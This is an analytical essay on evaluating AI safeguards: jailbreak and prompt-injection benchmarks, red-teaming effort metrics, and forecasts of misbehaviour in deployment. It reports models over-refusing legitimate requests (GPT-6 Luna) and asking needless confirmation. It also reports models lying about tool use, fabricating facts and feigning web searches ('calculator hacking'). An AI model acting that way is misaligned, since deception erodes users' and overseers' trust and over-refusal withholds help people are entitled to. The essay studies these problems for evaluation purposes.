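| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

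OpenAI explains that the older models' low scores are expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models, and that the prompts don't represent real traffic. The first row therefore doesn't show that the share of dangerous biology requests that get through in real use fell from 94.2% to 2.7% in one release, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it did. Elsewhere, OpenAI quotes the hacking result, 91.5% against 59%, as a sign that its new training techniques work.

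Astra could also have learned patterns in the attacks during training, because one of those attackers was GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on the program's attacks, its direct prompt injections now succeed against Sol about once in 2,000 attempts. This is progress against GPT-Red, but it doesn't show how well Sol would resist an attacker that works differently.

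OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, a program whose attacks it had not used in training. It reports only one combined score per category, but we can still calculate the minimum share of held-out prompts that Astra refused. In the first row, Astra fails on 2.7% of all the prompts. Even if every failure came from the held-out half, Astra would have failed on 5.4% of that half and refused the other 94.6%. By the same calculation, it refused at least 83% of the held-out hacking prompts. Astra's training therefore works against attacks beyond those it was trained on, but how far beyond depends on how similar the two attackers are, which OpenAI doesn't describe for this test.

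Using a held-out attacker does not remove the selection effect. Its prompts may be new to Astra, but they were written to beat older models, and nobody had the chance to write any against Astra. If Sol's failures had been rare accidents unrelated to Astra's, Astra would have scored very well even if it were just as vulnerable as Sol.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because attacks usually transfer between models to some extent. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5. Those attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but Astra's 2.7% would still be unusually low for a model no safer than its predecessor. I therefore read the table as good evidence that Astra is more robust than Sol, but no evidence that it is 35 times as robust.

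The comparison between GPT-6 Sol and Astra is fairer, because the attackers had targeted neither model. Astra refused more often in every category, by 5 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology and better on severe violence, but these differences may only reflect which model the attackers spent more time on.

### Astra and the Gray Swan attacks

The other Astra result looks less dramatic but is easier to trust. The success rate of Gray Swan's prompt injections within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The 1,810 attacks came from competitions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, before OpenAI released Sol in July and Astra in September. The competitors were therefore probably attacking neither model, so the selection effect shouldn't favour Astra over Sol.

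Two other factors could explain part of the fall. OpenAI describes the version of Astra in this test as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't describe Sol that way, so the comparison may include protections outside the model. Training data could also have contributed. After the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. If Gray Swan did the same in 2026, OpenAI could have trained Astra on attacks like those in the test.

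The 8.5% doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in real life, because every attack in the set had already beaten some model. In the earlier competition, such attacks worked far more often than the average attempt. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the selected ones. Competitors could also see the whole conversation they were inserting text into, which a real attacker usually can't. But the attacks in the set are fixed, and an attacker who can keep adjusting them to Astra may do better.

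A model's score also depends on which models the attacks originally beat. In the earlier competition, none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Weak models supply far more attacks than strong ones because they fail more often. A new model can therefore score well by resisting hundreds of easy attacks, even if it has trouble with the few hard ones.

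### Different without being better

In Dynabench's early days, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. A developer can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target model or by making different ones. They point out that someone could exploit this deliberately, for instance by avoiding all the training data that the target model used.

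A test made from one model's failures can even rank a safer model below a more dangerous one. A third invented model, C, fails on only 50 of the original 1,000 prompts, half as many as A or B, but A also fails on all 50. C therefore fails 50% of the test made from A's failures, while B fails only 40%.

Bowman and Dahl also argued that such tests lose coverage. If the target model handles some kind of question well, few examples of it enter the test, so a later model that handles it badly will lose few points. In safety testing, this could hide the return of a problem that seemed solved.

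Kiela and colleagues answered similar objections at about the same time in the Dynabench paper. They argued that when a system does critical work, its average performance is less interesting than its worst case. They admitted that they couldn't account for models that don't exist yet, but hoped that good, varied target models would be a reasonable approximation. To avoid losing coverage, they recommended testing every model on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

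Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things. Bowman and Dahl want a score that represents a skill as a whole, and a collection of one model's errors can't provide it. Kiela and colleagues want to find weaknesses, and searching for failures finds them faster than random sampling does. The worst-case argument is particularly strong for safety, since attackers also look for weaknesses. But it supports searching for each model's own worst cases, which a list of another model's worst cases doesn't provide.

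Bowman and Dahl suggested that adversarial competitions, in which people compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, could be useful alongside regular testing on ordinary data. The Gray Swan competition worked much like this. The organisers hid the models' names, and competitors could choose any model to attack. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

### What repeated rounds can achieve

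Kiela and colleagues also hoped that, if developers took the earlier rounds into account, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" as annotators kept finding them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, tested that hope mathematically for classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. They generously assume that developers can build a classifier that is wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of any data they receive, and that annotators can find every error the current classifier makes. Each new round mixes the original data with the errors from every earlier round, in equal parts, and at the end a vote among all the classifiers decides the category.

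Three rounds work very well. Take the simple case in which the original data already represent everything that matters:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of the inputs.
- Half of the data for the second classifier are the first one's errors. It can therefore be wrong on at most $2\epsilon$ of those errors, and on at most $2\epsilon$ of the original data.
- The data for the third classifier have three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most $3\epsilon$ of each part.

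The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. The share of such inputs is at most

$$\epsilon \cdot 2\epsilon + \epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon + 2\epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon = 11\epsilon^2 .$$

If each classifier can be wrong on 1% of its data, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of inputs. In the ideal case of $\epsilon = 0$, no two classifiers share an error, so the vote is always right.

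After that, progress can stall. Each round adds parts to the mixture, so each part makes up less of it. With a hundred equal parts, a classifier allowed a 1% error rate can get one part entirely wrong and lose everything it learned from annotators about those inputs. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the final error will be at least $\epsilon^2/8$, however many rounds there are and however developers weight the data and the votes.

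This result concerns only what is guaranteed, and the gap between $11\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^2/8$ means later rounds could still help. Some sequences of classifiers may also do much better. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a set of small images and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. They first removed every example that a base model got wrong, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still levelled off above zero, and on the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

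Developers can get a better guarantee by running the whole three-round process three times, starting each run from a mixture that includes the errors of earlier runs, and combining the three results by majority vote. The final error is then of order $\epsilon^3$, and Shirali and colleagues prove that this design can't guarantee anything better. It requires nine rounds in a fixed order, which is a lot of work for annotators.

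Some evidence points the other way. Phang and colleagues cite experiments by Eric Wallace and colleagues in which training over many successive rounds improved models. Three of the experimenters had also worked on Dynabench. The theorem is also about committees of classifiers, which chatbots are not, so we can't use it to predict how many rounds of red teaming will help the next GPT. It is still a good reason to keep testing new models on the oldest attacks, since fixing the latest ones may have undone an earlier fix.

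Disputed labels are a further problem, because a test made from the failures of a very safe model may consist largely of borderline cases. Shirali and colleagues show that if the share of inputs with random labels is larger than $\epsilon$, those inputs soon make up a substantial part of the data. Suppose 2% of requests to a chatbot are so borderline that the grader's verdict is a coin toss, and the chatbot truly fails on 0.5% of the rest. The borderline requests then produce two-thirds of the recorded failures. If the developer halves the true failure rate, they produce 80%. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where filtering with stronger models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

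### Safety tests that renew themselves

Several recent safety tests are designed to stay current without being tied to one target model. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with 200 harmful requests and uses eight published attack methods to turn them into jailbreaks for four small open models. A selection program then keeps the prompts that work best on those four. Everyone tests other models on the same list, and anyone can make a new edition by rerunning the program with newer models or attacks.

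The prompts transferred well to models that had played no part in making them. The single-turn edition that selected purely for success beat ten such models 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for the plain requests from HarmBench, the older test that supplied the 200 requests. But the hardest edition wasn't the best at telling models apart:

| How the program chose prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models that the test could separate |
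|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Best prompts for each harmful request | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 71.1% |

Zhang and colleagues count a pair of models as separated when the 95% intervals of the two success rates don't overlap. A prompt that succeeds against every model, or against none, can't be used to tell which model is safer. The middle option is probably best for comparing models, since it loses little separation and guarantees that every harmful request appears in the test.

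The industry consortium MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then with known jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Each plain prompt is the baseline for its own jailbroken versions, so the increase measures what the jailbreaks add. The consortium is planning version 1.1, with more attacks.

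Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons, including grading errors, real robustness and a failure to understand the altered prompts. The models may also recognise the style of a known jailbreak and refuse the prompt regardless of what it asks for, which would be a concern for any test built from old attacks, including OpenAI's. Evaluators could check this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and seeing whether the models refuse those too.

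Gray Swan renews its test by holding new competitions. In early 2026, Dziemian and colleagues announced that they would try to hold one every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. The 1,810 attacks used on Astra came from two later rounds. Holding new competitions is the most expensive of the three approaches, but it is the only one in which people directly attack each new generation of models.

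### Building a fairer test

Evaluators should collect failures from several models. A test made from the failures of both A and B would have 160 prompts, and each model would fail 100 of them, or 62.5%, so the two would correctly score the same. Using more source models also reduces the test's bias against any one of them. On the 2,679 attacks from the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, failed 16%. At most 369 of those attacks, nine for each of 41 scenarios, can have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's own failures. Even if all 369 had worked on it again, it would still have failed on about 36% of the others, so its own attacks can't explain the gap. Evaluators can make this check exact by also scoring each source model without the items taken from its own failures.

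A new model still has an advantage on such a test. Suppose it is exactly as safe as A and B, fails on 100 of the original prompts and shares 40 failures with each. It would fail only 25% to 50% of the 160-prompt test. To remove this advantage, evaluators have to search for new failures in every model they compare, including the newest, with the same attackers and budget. They can then run all the collected prompts on every model. An improvement is probably real if failures are harder to find in the new model, the prompts that cause them also make the old model fail, and most of the prompts that made the old model fail no longer work on the new one.

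Sometimes knowing the direction of the bias is enough to settle a question. The competition included Kimi K2 with reasoning on, and Dziemian and colleagues later ran the same attacks on it with reasoning off. Some of the attacks had been chosen because they had beaten the reasoning version, which should have put that version at a disadvantage, but it failed less often (30% against 35%). Correcting for this selection would strengthen the case that reasoning helped.

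Finally, a test needs a random sample of real conversations alongside the adversarial part, with a separate score. Evaluators can draw this sample without looking at which model failed. It needs to be large because most of the conversations will be easy, but it includes requests that models already handle well, which a search for failures leaves out. In the invented example, A and B would each fail about 10% of 1,000 new prompts drawn in the same way as the original ones, and C would fail about 5%, which is the right order.

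## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

A skilled attacker who looks for failures in a new model nearly always finds some. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarizes the institute's two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it attacked, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

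If every model can be broken, testing only whether an attack succeeds gives the same result each year and can't show progress. Evaluators therefore measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that computer security has long judged systems this way. A system's "work factor" is the amount of computing an attacker needs to break it, and a high enough work factor makes an attack impractical even though it is possible.

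### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. In both cases an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes, because the expert could find and apply a public vulnerability. Jailbreaking the second took over seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

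Other comparisons show how uneven the protection is. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, gave rough times for several of them in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025):

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One system, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
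| Recent systems from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The second row matters most for judging general claims about safeguards. A single model can be about 30 times as hard to break in one category as in others, because developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one kind of request. The institute also found dangerous requests within well-defended categories that models answered without any jailbreak.

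Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to protect. Their users can switch off monitoring and train away refusals, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. The institute broke them about as fast as it broke the less well-defended closed systems.

More capable models also don't automatically have better safeguards. Using data from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, the institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks. It found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Davies describes a slight upward trend, far too small to produce a change like the one in the first row. He and his colleagues instead credit the developers' investment in safeguards. That is plausible, since the second system came after several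 companies had added new layers of protection, but we can't determine from two systems what caused the difference between them.

### What "40 times" supports

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is a factor of 42, which the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording suggests a general trend, or at least successive models from one developer, but the institute refers only to two leading systems, which it doesn't name. If they came from different developers, part of the gap may not reflect progress over time, because recent systems from different developers differed by a factor of ten.

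The two times also cover different work. The seven hours include discovering the jailbreak, while the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent discovering the public vulnerability. If nobody had published that first attack, the first system might have taken hours to break too. If someone publishes the new jailbreak and the developer doesn't fix it, the second system will also take about 10 minutes to break.

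Luck also affects search times. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, search times vary widely, and one search of each system gives only a rough estimate of the averages. With observed times of 10 minutes and seven hours, the 95% interval for the ratio of the true averages runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. This simple model fits the first search badly because that expert already knew where to look, but it shows how imprecise a comparison based on a single pair of times can be.

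The time needed to find an attack also depends on who is searching and what they can see. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-6 Astra received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own red teamers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Both kinds of access make searching faster, so times measured with them probably underestimate how long an equally skilled ordinary user would need.

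The seven-hour result is still good news. By 2025, at least one developer's safeguards in one category could delay a specialist for most of a working day, even though the specialist presumably tried the known attacks first. Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of such a result six months earlier. He also called time "a pretty rough metric", and the ratio of the two times is rougher than either one.

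### Attackers change too

Comparing attack times measured a year apart can mislead, even when evaluators measure carefully, because the attackers have changed. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI says the private firms that test its models have learned its policies and safeguards over several launches and refined their methods. Attackers outside these companies learn from one another's published findings.

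The problem has the same shape as the earlier one with models and users. Suppose that a team needed four hours to break last year's model and needs four hours to break this year's. The full table of hours might look like this:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attackers | 4 | 16 |
| This year's attackers | 1 | 4 |

Today's attackers need four times as long to break the new model as the old one, so the safeguards have improved a great deal. The published figures, from top left to bottom right, show no change because attackers have also become four times as fast. These figures could also stay the same while the safeguards got weaker. If the experienced testers had left and their replacements needed eight hours to break the old model, four hours on the new one would mean that it was easier to break.

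Evaluators can fill in the bottom left cell by asking today's attackers to try to break the old model. The top right cell is for attacks on the new model by attackers who have only their old skills. People can't do this because they don't forget what they have learned, but evaluators can save an old version of an attack program and run it on the new model.

The bottom row is the right one for judging the developer's work. The diagonal is closer to what the public experiences, since real attackers also improve, so a government deciding whether safeguards are keeping up should look there. In this example, the safeguards are only just keeping up.

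Automated tools have since reduced the human labour needed to find a jailbreak, so hours of expert time leave out a growing part of the effort. Evaluators need to record computing as well. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, measured on a standard graphics processor. This covers the computing Astra used while under attack, but not what the attack programs used. The total shows how much OpenAI searched, but judging how hard Astra is to break also requires knowing how many jailbreaks the search found and how quickly. OpenAI says its searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and that it added protections against them.

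Two capable teams can reach opposite results on the same model. According to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. In July, Timm and colleagues found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had fixed the attacks that the institute reported, which may explain some of the difference. Timm and colleagues also used only static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's replies. Their result is about attackers who use common, ready-made methods rather than specialists like the institute's, who can invent new ones.

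### Success at different budgets

A single time or success rate describes only one level of effort, but attackers' effort ranges from one casual question to months of work. Evaluators can show the whole range by plotting success against the attacker's effort.

OpenAI does this for Astra with adaptive attackers, as in the many-turn test it introduced with GPT-5.4. At a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all $n$. If its score falls more slowly as $n$ grows, an attacker gains less from extra attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. It also describes these held-out attackers as quite different from the ones it trained Astra against, but makes no such claim about the stored jailbreak prompts. The older models faced the same attackers, so the comparison also runs along one row of the table above.

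The smaller GPT-6 Luna also improved, but OpenAI warns that some of its higher scores may come from refusing too much, including legitimate requests. The test covers only the model. A real attacker also has to get past the filters around it and avoid losing their account, so the curve probably overstates what a given number of attempts would achieve against the product.

These curves can cross. Take two invented models. An attempt on model X succeeds 2% of the time, whatever the request. Model Y always gives in on one request in ten and never on the rest. The table shows the share of requests on which each model holds out:

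| Attempts per request | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98% | 90.4% | 82% | 13% |
| Model Y | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

X is safer against people who try up to five times, and Y is safer against anyone more persistent. A company worried about casual misuse and one worried about organised criminals could reasonably choose different models.

A curve can also show how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes this number as a standard score, Budget@τ, where τ is the share of requests the attacker wants answered. It predicts the score from a small number of attempts by estimating how much the chance of success varies between requests. The score is easy to understand, but the choice of τ can change which model looks safer. X looks safer at 5%,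 where the attacker needs three attempts per request with X and one with Y. Y looks safer at 50%, which takes 35 attempts per request with X and can never be reached with Y.

Attempts also differ in how much computing they use, so Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against the number of arithmetic operations. They ran three kinds of attack on the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. To succeed on half of the requests, the attacks needed about 26, 72 and 504 trillion operations per request. Comparing them at ten attempts each would have treated the first and third attacks as equal in effort, although the third needed about 20 times as much computing.

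Their results show too that resistance depends on the kind of attack. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training:

| Success within ten attempts | Original | Extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 98% | 75% |
| Second attack | 86% | 83% |
| Third attack | 36% | 67% |

The training made the model harder to break with the first attack, made little difference to the second, and nearly doubled the success of the third, so no single effort figure could describe the change. The effort needed to break one model also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm.

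Counting operations makes a larger model appear harder to break, even if the attack succeeds after the same number of attempts, because the total includes the computing that the target model uses to answer. Also, someone who attacks a commercial model pays the company's price, not the cost of its computing. Counting operations works best for comparing attacks on one model or on models of the same size.

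Money is easier to interpret, and Timm and colleagues use it for their leaderboard. Where they found no universal jailbreak, they calculated a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. These prices are for an attacker who already has the testers' toolkit. The lower bound depends on how much testing they did, so a longer search that still found nothing would raise it even if the model hadn't changed.

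Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for the previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either. Their test can separate Grok from Claude, but it can't show whether the newest Claude model is harder to break than Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison would require attackers strong enough to break both.

### The same search on four generations

Evaluators can also fix the attacker's effort and count the successes, instead of measuring how long an attacker needs. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) did this with four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An automated program searched for attacks on each model from scratch, making about 10,000 attempts per search. It kept the best attack it found for each combination of attack method and kind of harm, up to 288 in all. The attack success rate is the share of these kept attacks that worked, so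 it doesn't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds.

Mitra ran three searches on each model, with different random starting points. The averages in the second version of the paper, from November 2026, are:

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got a harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks that got any answer except a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
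| Harmful answers to plain requests, with no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 appears easier to break than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 harder than both. The same program attacked every model, so attackers' learning can't explain the pattern. Mitra could test all four models, including the old ones, against a 2026 attacker because Google had released their weights.

Three searches per model are too few to rule out chance by the usual standard. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than all three for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%). But six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those divisions separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so a complete separation would arise by chance 10% of the time. Mitra claims no statistical significance. The first version of the paper reported probabilities of about 3% because of a programming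 error. With four searches per model, the smallest possible probability would have been 2.9%, so one more search per model could have been enough to meet the standard.

The second version also changed what counts as a success. The first had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, but many of those answers are harmless, such as general security advice in response to a request for malware. Mitra now also requires the grader to judge the answer harmful, which cut Gemma 3's rate from 68.7% to 33.7% and Gemma 4's from 33.9% to 12.3%. The order of the models stayed the same, but the success rate of copyright attacks fell from 100% on every generation to between 16% and 34%.

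The grader remains a weak point. Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the grader had called harmful, and the larger model agreed on 34. It agreed on 18 of 21 answers about cybercrime, but only 11 of 19 about misinformation and copyright. Most of Gemma 4's remaining failures are in those last two areas, so its true failure rate may be even lower than 12.3%.

Mitra also replayed each model's attacks on the other generations, and this part of the study is the most useful for judging other safety claims. Attacks from the other generations got harmful answers from Gemma 3 no more than 6.7% of the time. Someone who had only replayed Gemma 2's attacks would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to 6.7% or less, and might have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer. A fresh search showed that the success rate had risen. Gemma 3's attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when replayed on Gemma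 4, compared with 12.3% for a fresh search. Both methods showed an improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, but replay exaggerated it, giving a success rate about a fifth of the one from the fresh search.

The overall rate hides large differences between kinds of harm, as it did with the Claude models. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation. The misinformation results for Gemma 4 varied widely between searches. The models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and the last two can handle images, so the study doesn't show which change made Gemma 3 weaker or Gemma 4 stronger.

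### A protocol for comparable campaigns

These studies suggest how to run a red-teaming campaign whose results can be compared with next year's.

**The target and the definition of success should stay fixed.** Everyone should attack the same version of each model, with the same safeguards and access. If the company repairs weaknesses during the campaign, the repaired model is a new target with its own results. The organisers should also write down in advance what counts as a universal jailbreak, and check each candidate on requests that the attackers haven't seen. Timm and colleagues reduce the amount of testing by doing it in stages. They first try an attack on eight requests in a field, then on 24 new ones if it works on at least half, and use the full set of 72 only if it passes again. An attack that works on 75% of requests would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

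**Attackers should get the same budget for each model they test.** The budget should cover working hours, computing and fees for using other models. If an attacker gets 40 hours and $2,000 for one model, they should get the same for the next.

Each campaign should include both new testers and testers from the previous campaign. If only the returning testers are getting faster, experience with the company's systems is probably the reason. The campaign should also include attack programs running on their own, in both last year's version and the newest one.

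Today's attackers should attack both last year's model and the new one, with the same budget for each. Half the teams should start with the old model and half with the new one, because what they learn on the first will help them with the second. Before timing begins, the organisers should run all known attacks on both models and report those results separately. This avoids comparing 10 minutes spent using a public attack with seven hours spent inventing a new one.

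**The stopping rule should be set beforehand.** Each team stops only when it has a confirmed success or has used up its budget, even if the attack seems hopeless or the first results look good enough to publish.

**Log all the hours, including the unsuccessful ones.** Suppose that six teams have 40 hours for each model. On the old one, all of them succeed, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 11 hours. On the new one, two succeed after 14 and 31 hours and four run out of time. The average of the successful times rises from 6 hours to 22.5, or about fourfold. But this ignores 160 hours in which four teams found nothing. If the chance of success is constant over time, the better estimate divides all the hours by the number of successes:

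$$\text{old model: } \frac{36}{6} = 6 \text{ hours}, \qquad \text{new model: } \frac{14+31+4\times 40}{2} = 102.5 \text{ hours}.$$

The new model is then about 17 times as hard to break. If we treat the results as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 4 to 150. That is still wide, but it clearly excludes "no change", which was barely possible using one expert's time on each model.

If no team succeeds, the logged hours still give a lower bound on the average time an attack takes. A search of $H$ hours that finds nothing suggests, with 95% confidence, an average of at least $H/3$ hours, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The lower bound for attackers like them would be 200 hours if they had spent 600 hours between them, but only 10 if they had spent 30.

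## Estimating failure rates on real traffic

A company has to examine its production traffic to find out how often ordinary users get an unsafe answer. The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak doesn't show this, because most people who use a chatbot never attack it.

### Counting failures in a sample

The prevalence of a failure is how often it occurs in production traffic. A company can estimate it by drawing turns at random, where a turn is one reply from the model, and having a grader label each one. If the grader finds 35 failures in 700,000 turns, the estimate is 5 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 7. The rate per conversation is higher when conversations have several turns. If failures are independent, a 20-turn conversation has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing at least one.

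At rates this low, even rare false alarms can outnumber real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 adds 10 false failures per 100,000 turns, twice the number of real ones in this example. Some graders are much less accurate. When OpenAI used a model to check the facts in GPT-5's answers to realistic questions, the grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI read the disagreements and found the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers. Checking facts is harder than recognising most forbidden content, but a published prevalence is always the rate at which a particular grader flags replies.

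Timing is the other drawback. By the time a company can count a new model's failures in production, users have already met them.

### Simulating a release

Deployment simulation tries to estimate the same rates before release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation only up to that message. This opening may contain several earlier messages and replies.
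2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list of tracked behaviours and freezes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

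Freezing the instructions means that the same standard applies before and after release.

The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations are with GPT-5.4, from a two-week period that began a week after its release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. For all nine, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

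Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were real predictions, since Williams and colleagues worked out the earlier ones after the fact. They registered a first set in early March, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the figures used to judge the forecasts, and both corrections made their method look worse. They publish the results for all three stages, so readers can check how much the changes mattered.

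### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to badly wrong. These are six of the 20, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
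| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this problem would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

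Over three releases and 20 behaviours, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but repeating the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation, because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested their forecasts against that rule and found no overall gain (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had the worse average score. Their scoring method gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them decide the result. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out, and would have lost by much more if lying about tools had been. Twenty behaviours in one release are too few to show which method is better.

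The simulation was more accurate than last period's rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. The comparison also favours the simulation, because the first group includes only behaviours for which last period's rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. The better argument for simulating is that it can reveal a change in advance, as it did for lying about tools, while last period's rate never can.

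A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know if failures will become more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in forbidden content across three releases, and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted seven, which gives the 92% and 54% accuracy figures mentioned earlier. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were about extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right on nine of ten changes and the Challenging Prompts on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with eight correct for the simulation and nine for the Challenging Prompts.

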